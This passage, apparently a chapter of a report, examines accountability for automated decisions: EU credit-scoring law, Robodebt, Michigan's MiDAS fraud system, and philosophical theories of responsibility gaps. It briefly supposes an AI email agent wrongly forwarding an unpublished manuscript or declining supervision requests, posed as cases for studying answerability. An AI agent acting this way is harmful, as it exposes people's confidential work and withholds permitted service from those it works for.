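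Under this test, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), whether a score is a decision depends on what the buyer does with it. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score is a decision when the agency sends it to the first bank but not when it sends it to the second. Yet the agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever the score is used for.

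German courts are divided over how to establish that a lender relied on a score. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025) that a company which pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise. The Munich Higher Regional Court took up the same question in an advisory order that July, according to Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD, 2025). The burden of proof could decide most cases. A rejected applicant can't see the lender's rules, so if she has to prove that the lender followed the score, she may lose even when it did. Bayreuth's presumption is fairer, because the companies have the evidence and can produce it if they weighed other factors.

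### Refused within a minute

In a case decided by Austria's data protection authority, an energy supplier and a credit agency blamed each other (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In October 2023, a man used a switching service to apply for energy from the supplier, which trades as Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another cancelling the contract because of his credit rating. The second email referred him to the credit agency, KSV1870, for any questions.

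KSV1870 said it had only passed on a score and had no power over whom the supplier accepted. The supplier said Article 22 did not apply to its refusal, because the man had found another contract and suffered no significant harm. When he asked the supplier for an explanation, it referred him to what KSV1870 had told him about the score. He put his score at 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested it automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. After he objected, the supplier offered him a different tariff in January 2024, nearly three months after the refusal, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. KSV1870 checked the score by hand only after he wrote to it in February, and then gave him a better one.

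The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions. The supplier had refused the man without any human involvement, and KSV1870's score was the main, if not the only, reason for the refusal. The authority found the supplier's decision lawful but KSV1870's unlawful, because KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no law authorised its scoring and he had not consented. It banned KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions unless he agrees.

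The authority considered the supplier's decision necessary for the contract and therefore lawful. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Checking even 6,000 by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The authority thought the supplier could not reasonably be expected to pay for that. It also rejected payment in advance as an alternative because that might put the supplier at a competitive disadvantage.

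Nearly any company that automates because it has many customers could make this argument. Bank of America also said that its claims were too numerous to investigate one by one. If volume makes automation necessary, Article 22 gives people the least protection against the companies that make the most decisions. The authority also assumed that an employee would have to check every application, but the supplier could have let its software accept people with good scores and had employees check only the refusals. That would have taken far fewer than 18 people and would have helped this applicant, whose score improved as soon as somebody looked at it.

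The two parts of the decision are also an odd combination, because the supplier may automate its refusals but depends on a score that the agency may not produce without consent. Suppliers will probably ask applicants to agree to scoring, and applicants who need electricity may feel they have little choice.

noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the man, reported that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

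### What counts as an explanation

Both companies in the Austrian case had also failed to explain themselves. KSV1870 had told the man that each variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The authority said this explained nothing, because those are the only effects a variable could have.

The standard it applied came from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency claimed its methods were trade secrets. According to the Maltese data protection commissioner (IDPC, 2025), the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision.

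CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer, but did not have to hand over its algorithm. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides what to disclose by weighing the agency's interest against the customer's.

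For the furniture seller, such an explanation might be: "We froze your account because five people who had never paid you before did so in one evening, and you sent on most of the money. If only two of them had paid you, we would have left it open." She could answer by showing the bank her advertisement for the sofa and her new lease. But the same explanation would help a criminal, who would learn to use two accounts instead of one. A bank therefore has a better reason for secrecy than a credit agency, whose customers can improve their scores mainly by paying their bills. The bank could still tell her which payments caused the freeze without revealing the exact cut-off, and give the cut-off to a court if she sues.

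Explaining decisions on request takes much less work than reviewing every case in advance, because only people the system has refused or restricted will ask. Authorities have also begun to penalise companies that don't provide explanations. Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

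### Two proposals to loosen the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposed version would set out when automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Under this rule, the Austrian energy supplier would not have needed to show that manual checks would take 18 employees.

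The change may not survive. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to remove it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments agreed their position on the data package on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament was expected to agree its own in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text, and the current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

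The United Kingdom has already gone further. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a more permissive rule. A British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision entirely by machine. Unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, the company can rely on most of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result.

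The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee who approves everything should not count. It doesn't say whether a score can be a decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU. The legal position of a customer whose lender relies on another company's score is therefore less certain in Britain than in the EU.

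Supporters of the British approach can argue that the EU's prohibition protects people less than it appears to. The Austrian energy supplier was eventually allowed to automate its refusals, and a quick correction would have helped the applicant most. On this view, it is better to let companies automate and make them fix their mistakes. That is reasonable if people find out about a mistake, understand it and can get someone to correct it before it does much damage. American lawyers have worked on those conditions for longer than European lawyers have, because the US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process.

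### Technological due process

Due process has traditionally meant notice and a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because someone with no other income may not be able to wait for a later one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that courts should decide how much procedure a case requires by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

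In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined both notice and hearings. A notice is of little use if the agency cannot say why its software stopped someone's benefits, and a hearing does little good if the official in charge assumes the computer must be right. Programmers also change the law unintentionally when they translate it into code. They had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Nobody had voted on those rules or had a chance to comment on them, and each applied to everyone whose case it matched.

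Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can give proper notice. Under this proposal, officials who hold hearings would learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the software. Agencies would test their systems against cases with known answers, publish the code, and avoid automating decisions that require discretion.

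She also thought that courts should apply the *Mathews* test differently to software. If an expert would charge $20,000 to examine a system that wrongly denied someone $500, that case alone does not justify the expense. But if the same faulty rule denied 1,000 people $500 each, the examination costs $20 per person and could recover $500,000. A court that weighs only the case before it will therefore undervalue an investigation of the system.

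These constitutional protections bind governments, so the furniture seller could not use them against a private bank. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz address this gap in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014). They argue that privacy law concentrates on how data is collected, while much of the harm comes later, when a company infers something damaging from harmless data. Their best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant. A customer who had agreed to let Target record her purchases had not told it she was pregnant.

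Crawford and Schultz want companies that use predictions to make decisions about people to follow a similar procedure. A company would have to disclose what kinds of predictions it makes and what data it uses. Someone harmed by a prediction could then examine the data and reasoning behind it and challenge them before a neutral third party, who would not have to accept the company's claim that its methods are accurate.

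One objection is that hearings would be expensive, since companies make vast numbers of predictions and most of them do no harm. Crawford and Schultz limit the problem by concentrating on predictions that determine how a company treats someone. A more difficult objection is that a hearing works best when there is a fact to find, such as how much someone earned, and the furniture seller cannot prove that she won't commit fraud in the future. She can correct false data, point to a fact the model left out and argue that the threshold is too low, but that may not be enough to clear her.

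Systems that judge the past should therefore be much easier to correct, because payslips and bank statements can show what happened. The governments of Australia and Michigan ran such systems, and both systems went wrong on a large scale.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. But the amount someone can claim depends on what she earns each fortnight, which annual figures do not show. The department often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

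Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the second half. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. But her earnings for the year, A$26,000, average A$1,000 a fortnight. If she had earned that while unemployed, her benefits would have been A$450 lower each fortnight, so over 13 fortnights averaging creates a debt of A$5,850. Averaging works for people with steady earnings all year, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

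The scheme also shifted the job of finding evidence from staff to the people being assessed. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for records. Under the automated version introduced in 2016, the department wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system used the average. Some letters went to old addresses, so some people first heard of their debts from a collection agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Australian government, reported in 2017 that the department had planned about 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17, compared with around 20,000 a year under the manual process.

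People could appeal, and some won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average did not prove a debt and that the department could not make people disprove it. The department did not challenge the ruling in a higher court, but it went on raising debts in the same way. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn about the ruling. Citron's version of the *Mathews* test is meant to solve this problem, where an appeal corrects one debt but leaves the rule that produced it in place.

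In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student. When the court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

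The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, after new evidence emerged about what officials knew.

Much of that evidence came from a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel witnesses) led by Catherine Holmes. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with the legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a change in the law. Morrison rejected the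 finding. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Consequences for individuals came slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most had already left, so the commission could not sanction them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the government stopped using averages alone.

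The applicant in the SCHUFA case needed an explanation of a secret formula. Robodebt's error was easy to understand, because the scheme divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as what a person earned each fortnight. Many Australians had already pointed this out and needed officials to accept it. An explanation is of limited value if the organisation giving it does not have to stop using a rule that somebody has shown to be wrong.

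### MiDAS

The Australian government claimed money back but usually did not accuse people of dishonesty. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' information and their employers' records. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so people who had worked for part of that time and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden their wages.

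When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not respond within ten days, or chose an answer that the software treated as an admission, it found her guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. She had 30 days to appeal, but many people learned of the finding only after the deadline.

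Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two databases does not show intent. An employer may have entered the wrong date, or the claimant may have misunderstood a question. The software treated silence as proof of dishonesty, even though the claimant may never have seen the question.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, the agency had wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. An earlier review of about 22,000 of the fully automated findings had put the error rate at 93%. The 44% rate shows that a process involving people could still be wrong nearly half the time. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because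 the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

The fully automated findings had a precision of 15%. That is better than the fictional bank's 8% under its loose threshold, but the bank only freezes an account because of what might happen, while Michigan declared people guilty of something they had supposedly done. The agency could also have discovered its error rate much sooner by telephoning the claimants and employers in a few hundred cases and counting the mistakes. The bank can't check its decisions this way because it can't see what a customer would have done if the account had not been frozen.

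The state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to another job in January 2017, and by August the agency had refunded about $21 million. The refunds did not compensate people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt in the meantime, and the state argued that these people could not sue it for damages. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could, because the agency had allegedly taken their property without the due process guaranteed by the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later, seven years after the case began.

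Michigan also amended its law in 2017 to bar the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must now examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion, but this will protect claimants only if the agency gives the employee time to call them.

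## Who is responsible when no one person decided

Suppose the furniture seller gets a hearing, and the bank admits that it should never have frozen her account. By now the bank also employs the two hurried reviewers described earlier. When she asks who is responsible, the bank finds that four parties contributed to the mistake:

- A data supplier sold the bank a list of recent changes of address. The list was three weeks out of date, so it did not show her move.
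- The vendor's model retrains itself every night on newly confirmed frauds. After a run of thefts, it began giving higher scores to payments like hers.
- The bank chose the loose threshold and assigned two people to review 10,890 cases.
- A reviewer spent 26 seconds on her file and confirmed the freeze.

Suppose also that her account would have stayed open if any one of the four had acted differently. Each can truthfully say that its own part would have done no harm without the other three.

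Her question is hard to answer because many people contributed and because nobody foresaw what the model would learn overnight. Better records would make it easier to trace who did what, but they would not help anyone find a person who foresaw the change in the score if nobody did.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible, but he rejected the two common solutions of holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole organisation responsible. A minister may have known nothing about a decision, and blaming a whole department treats a clerk who objected the same as one who went along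 with it.

Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, by asking whether she contributed to the result and whether she did so knowingly and freely. An official may answer that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway, that she did not know, or that she had no choice, and an investigator can check each of these excuses. Responsible people are harder to find when many people are involved, but they all escape blame only if every one of them has a good excuse. The bank's reviewer has a fairly good one, because her job allowed her 26 seconds. The managers who designed that job have a much worse one, because they knew how many cases there were.

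In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, summarise the four barriers she described:

- *Many hands.* Many people contribute to a computer system, so it is hard to attribute responsibility for what it does.
- *Bugs.* Developers present errors as unavoidable and therefore as nobody's fault.
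- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent. A helpline employee does this when he tells a customer that "the system" froze her account.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim an owner's rights over their software while denying responsibility for the harm it does.

Bugs are a weaker excuse than they seem, because a particular error may have been preventable even though all large programs contain some. The supplier could have put a date on its list, and the vendor could have made the model reject old data.

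*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has become harder since Nissenbaum wrote. A software company in the 1990s might have used other firms' components, but it combined them into one product. Companies now often rent AI as a service that runs on the provider's computers. Data passes between firms while the product is in use, and each firm can change the part it controls. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that belong to others. If one service is biased, every product that uses it inherits the bias. The makers of those products may notice only when something goes wrong, and may be unable to trace the fault.

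A firm in such a chain can usually see only the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". In the furniture seller's case, the supplier does not know that a missing address can lead to a freeze, and the vendor does not know how old the bank's list is. This is a serious problem for laws that require firms to assess risks in advance, because a good assessment needs knowledge of how a system was made and how people use it, and often no single firm has both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from the interaction of several firms' products, so no firm could have found it by examining only its own product.

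Providers also benefit from some of this confusion. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers use this imbalance to impose standard contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use it. This is a new form of what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act, under which a firm that used a general service for a new purpose could become responsible for how someone else had trained it. The final Act kept a version of that rule, but in most cases it requires the original provider to cooperate and share information.

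They offer no complete solution, though they suggest tracking how data moves between firms and requiring providers to find out who their customers are. They insist that accountability should go to the firms that actually control the relevant part of the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would similarly divide responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A regulator can apply those criteria only if it knows which firms are involved, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have still done relatively little to document the relationships between them.

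### Machines that nobody can predict

An investigator who could see the whole chain would still find nobody who foresaw the change in the model's scores. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this will happen more and more often. He begins with a candle. A man who burns down his house while using one properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The user has control because he knows what to expect, either from an operating manual or, as with a candle, from common knowledge.

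Machines that learn while they operate upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that finds it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. His argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
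2. If a machine learns in operation, its maker and its operator cannot predict or control what it will do.
3. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.
4. Society cannot do without these machines.

He concludes that some harms will leave nobody who is justly responsible, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge this gap.

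The premise about control is plausible for blame, but control can be indirect. A driver who falls asleep has no control over her car when it crashes, but people blame her for setting out exhausted. The law does not always require control. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite she could not have foreseen. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

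The premise about prediction is true of particular actions but much less true of kinds of action. The vendor could not have known that its model would flag the furniture seller on a certain evening, but it could easily have known that a model which changes every night, with nobody checking the changes, would sometimes start flagging honest people. Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. But a person deciding whether to install a lift needs to know that sort of figure. The vendor also chose to let the model learn unsupervised. It could have tested each new version against the old one before releasing it, much as the Court of Justice requires human review before a system for screening air passengers changes its own criteria.

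The premise about supervision combines two obstacles, impossibility and expense. Nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building by hand, but an organisation can choose to pay for supervision that is merely expensive. Proper review of the bank's freezes would cost far less than the harm it would prevent, so the bank cannot claim that supervision was impossible.

Whether society needs these machines also depends on the task. Matthias mentions planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. A bank could look for fraud with a model that changes only when somebody approves an update. If a hospital needs an unpredictable machine, that need would help justify using it, but justifying a decision is something a responsible person does.

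Critics can therefore reply that anyone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system exposes other people to a foreseeable risk. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes two candidates for responsibility on this view, the designers who should have foreseen the risk and the users who chose to apply the system to real decisions. Matthias considers part of this reply in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. But he calls this "a different point" and adds that no safer system may have been available. The injured child's parents would probably disagree that the point is different, and would want to know why the manufacturer let a toy change the way it runs in homes with small children.

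The reply works less well when the risk was worth taking. Suppose the vendor tested its model thoroughly and warned the bank about its limits, and the system prevented a lot of fraud. Nobody acted wrongly, but an honest customer still lost the use of her money. Matthias gives an example where this kind of outcome seems acceptable. A technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. This is much harder to accept when the loss falls on one person who never agreed to the risk. So a gap in blame remains, but it is smaller than the one Matthias describes because it covers only the bad results of reasonable risks.

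*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But responsibility should not require complete control. An employer does not completely control her staff, but she can still be at fault for hiring carelessly or giving bad instructions.

### Whether technology creates a gap at all

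*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides this debate into fatalists such as Matthias, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, and those in between, who propose new forms of responsibility. Deflationists can point out that courts and insurers dealt with accidents that were nobody's fault long before machine learning. Bank of America's cardholders could also turn to courts and regulators, but many of them waited years for a result.

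The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no such gap. In his view, Matthias treats responsibility too rigidly, when it is a flexible set of practices that includes blaming, asking for reasons, demanding repairs and insisting that someone do better. If one of these does not fit a case, another usually will. Some can even be directed at the machine itself, for instance by correcting it. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh that gives this view some support, which found that ordinary people do spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems.

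Tigard is right that an injured customer can still ask for something when there is no person to blame. But holding the machine partly responsible can also make it seem legitimate to use the computer as a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum describes. If the furniture seller accepts that the model was partly responsible and that the vendor has corrected it, the managers who chose the threshold may never have to explain their decision.

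In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias gave a more political account of how to close the gap. In his view, society would have to confront the big technology firms and wealthy people whose money lets them disregard the rules. This problem differs from the one he described in 2004, because a company that ignores the rules may know what its machines will do.

### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the responsibility gap" is really a name for four problems:

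- In a *culpability gap*, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This is the problem Matthias described.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved do not understand the system well enough to explain their own conduct to each other or to those they have affected. The reviewer cannot tell the furniture seller why her score was high.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens and the bodies that represent them cannot get an account from the institutions that use the system.
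- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build and run a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in future.

The first three gaps concern harm that has already happened, while an active responsibility gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. The gaps also have different causes. Systems that learn can make it difficult to assign blame, but a secretive contract can produce a public accountability gap even if the software is a simple list of rules. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

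Because the causes differ, a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes an auditing method that uses records of AI agents' actions to trace the causes of a bad outcome afterwards. It targets the culpability and public accountability gaps, because courts and regulators cannot judge anyone without evidence. Even a perfect record would not make the vendor's engineers more careful, and it might still make no sense to the reviewer or the customer. The Australian royal commission gave the public a detailed account of Robodebt, but most of the officials at fault could no longer be sanctioned.

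Closing one gap carelessly can widen another. If the bank dismisses the reviewer, it may appear to have found the culprit, but she would only be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Her colleagues would learn not to record how little time they spend on each file, and the bank would know less about why its reviews fail.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the head of a research group uses an AI agent to manage her email. She gives it sensible rules and checks its work regularly, but it forwards a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person in circumstances nobody could have foreseen. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that she owes her colleague an answer even though she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea Kiener developed in earlier work.

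A person is answerable in this sense when others can legitimately demand reasons from them, which is different from deserving blame. The group leader can justify what happened by showing that her rules were right and nothing went wrong. She can excuse it by conceding that her rules had a gap she could not reasonably have noticed. She can also show that her agent did not cause the harm, or that guarding against it was not part of her role. If she can give none of these replies, she should acknowledge what happened or apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse her conduct.

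She owes this answer to the people whose interests her role required her to protect. The colleague is one of them, and a student would be another if the agent had kept declining requests for supervision. They still have a right to an answer even though the software cannot reconstruct why it acted as it did.

The theory's claim that the group leader must answer without being at fault needs the most defence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no chance to stop that particular message, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking. Baum and colleagues think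 this earlier opportunity is enough. Relying on it also avoids Matthias's problem, because nobody needs to have foreseen the particular action.

More than one person can have had a chance to take precautions. If the agent ignored the group leader's rules because of a software defect, the software's provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so the group leader and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same leak. They therefore expect too many responsible people rather than too few, which they consider an easier problem because someone only has to decide who should answer first.

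The theory offers limited help to an injured person. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires that the actor may face consequences, but a company could satisfy a demand for reasons with a well-written letter. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They designed the theory for anticipatory oversight, in which a person controls a system through rules set before it acts, and they limit it to a single overseer. They say extending it to institutions or to several people who share the oversight would require more work, and the furniture seller's case involves both.

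### Luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when someone's moral position depends on things outside her control. Suppose two group leaders give their agents identical rules, but only one agent meets the situation that leads to a leak. If only that agent's leader has to answer for the leak, responsibility appears to depend on luck. There is also a danger that people will treat her bad luck as a fault, because they can easily go from saying that her rules happened not to cover the situation to saying that they were inadequate.

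Baum and colleagues accept that their theory does not eliminate moral luck. They reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do within the scope of their roles, whether things go well or badly. Luck can affect what kind of answer a leader can give, but she can still offer an excuse if she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. They add that taking on any role means accepting some luck.

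In theory, the reply protects the unlucky leader from unfair blame. But the people judging whether her rules were reasonable will know about the leak, and hindsight may make the hole in them look obvious. The leaders' burdens also remain unequal, since nobody will ask the lucky one for an explanation. That inequality seems tolerable if the unlucky leader owes only an explanation and perhaps an apology. Bernard Williams, one of the philosophers who introduced the idea of moral luck, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he felt no differently about the death than a passer-by would, even though they would not want him punished.

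### Paying without being at fault

The law has long used strict liability, commonly for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. Under strict liability, someone must compensate for a harm even if she took every reasonable precaution. Strict moral answerability is strict in the same sense, but the responsible party owes an explanation instead of compensation. A party can give one without ever giving the other. For example, a bank can buy insurance to cover compensation, but the insurer cannot explain why the bank chose its threshold.

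Strict liability suits long supply chains because the injured person does not have to prove which firm was careless. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes in discussing Cobbe and colleagues' work that the problem of many hands has already led to calls for strict liability for algorithmic systems, or for enterprise liability, which treats the firms involved as one business. In 1996, Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise warns that asking only who must pay overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility.

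The difference between strict liability and liability for fault matters most when a company has been careful. Suppose the bank reviews all 10,890 cases properly. On the earlier assumptions, its staff would unfreeze the accounts of 80% of the honest customers, leaving about 2,000 with frozen accounts. Those customers would get nothing if the law requires fault, but under strict liability the bank would pay them $180 each, or about $360,000 in total.

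Existing law may not help people harmed by automated decisions. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but a customer whose only loss is financial cannot claim under it. Compensation may also fail to satisfy people who want to see somebody punished, a problem the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

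### One account and four parties

We can compare the theories using two versions of the case of the furniture seller's account. In the first, described at the start of this section, the bank cut corners. In the second, the supplier's list was up to date, the vendor tested every change to its model, and the bank employed 23 reviewers. One reviewer rang the seller twice, but the seller was carrying boxes and did not hear her phone.

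| | The bank cut corners | Everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | The managers who chose the threshold and the staffing deserve blame | Nobody deserves blame |
| Responsibility gap | The managers deserve blame for the staffing, but nobody does for the change in the score | Nobody deserves blame |
| Strict moral answerability | The bank and the vendor owe answers, and the managers may deserve blame | The bank and the vendor still owe answers |
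| Strict liability for the bank | The bank pays $180 | The bank pays $180 |

If the bank cut corners, the approaches differ mostly in how they treat the vendor. Matthias would excuse the vendor for a score that nobody could predict. Under Thompson's approach, the vendor's responsibility would depend on whether its engineers knew that unchecked retraining was risky and were free to do otherwise, which seems likely. Under strict moral answerability, the vendor would have to explain why it let the model change overnight, whether or not those conditions were met. If only the bank is strictly liable, the vendor pays nothing unless the bank can recover the money from it, which the vendor's standard contract probably prevents.

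The supplier's responsibility is harder to judge. It provided an old list and could have put a date on it, but it did not know that anyone would freeze accounts because of it. If it promised the bank a current list, it is at fault under almost any theory. If it sold the list for mailing catalogues and the bank used it for something else, the bank bears most of the responsibility. The supplier might then owe the bank an explanation of how it compiles its lists, but protecting the furniture seller was probably never part of its role.

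Strict moral answerability could treat the reviewer unfairly. She had some opportunity to take care, so the theory seems to make her answerable along with her employer, the bank, which might leave the apology to her. She should be answerable only in proportion to that opportunity. She can explain what she looked at and how long she had, but the managers who gave her 26 seconds should answer any further questions.

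When everyone took reasonable care, the theories differ on whether the furniture seller is owed anything. Under those based on blame, her loss was bad luck and she is owed nothing. One of the other two entitles her to an explanation and the other to $180. She has a good claim to both, because the bank froze her account to protect other people and she had done nothing to justify it.

The bank should answer first, since it is the only one of the four that she has dealt with. It can do so properly only if the vendor and the supplier have to answer to it. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice solved a similar problem by giving the applicant a claim against the agency that held the explanation. Before it buys a score, a bank can secure a comparable right through a contract that requires the vendor to explain any disputed freeze within a few days. A large bank could probably insist on that term,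 but a small one might have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

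## Machines that act faster than people can intervene

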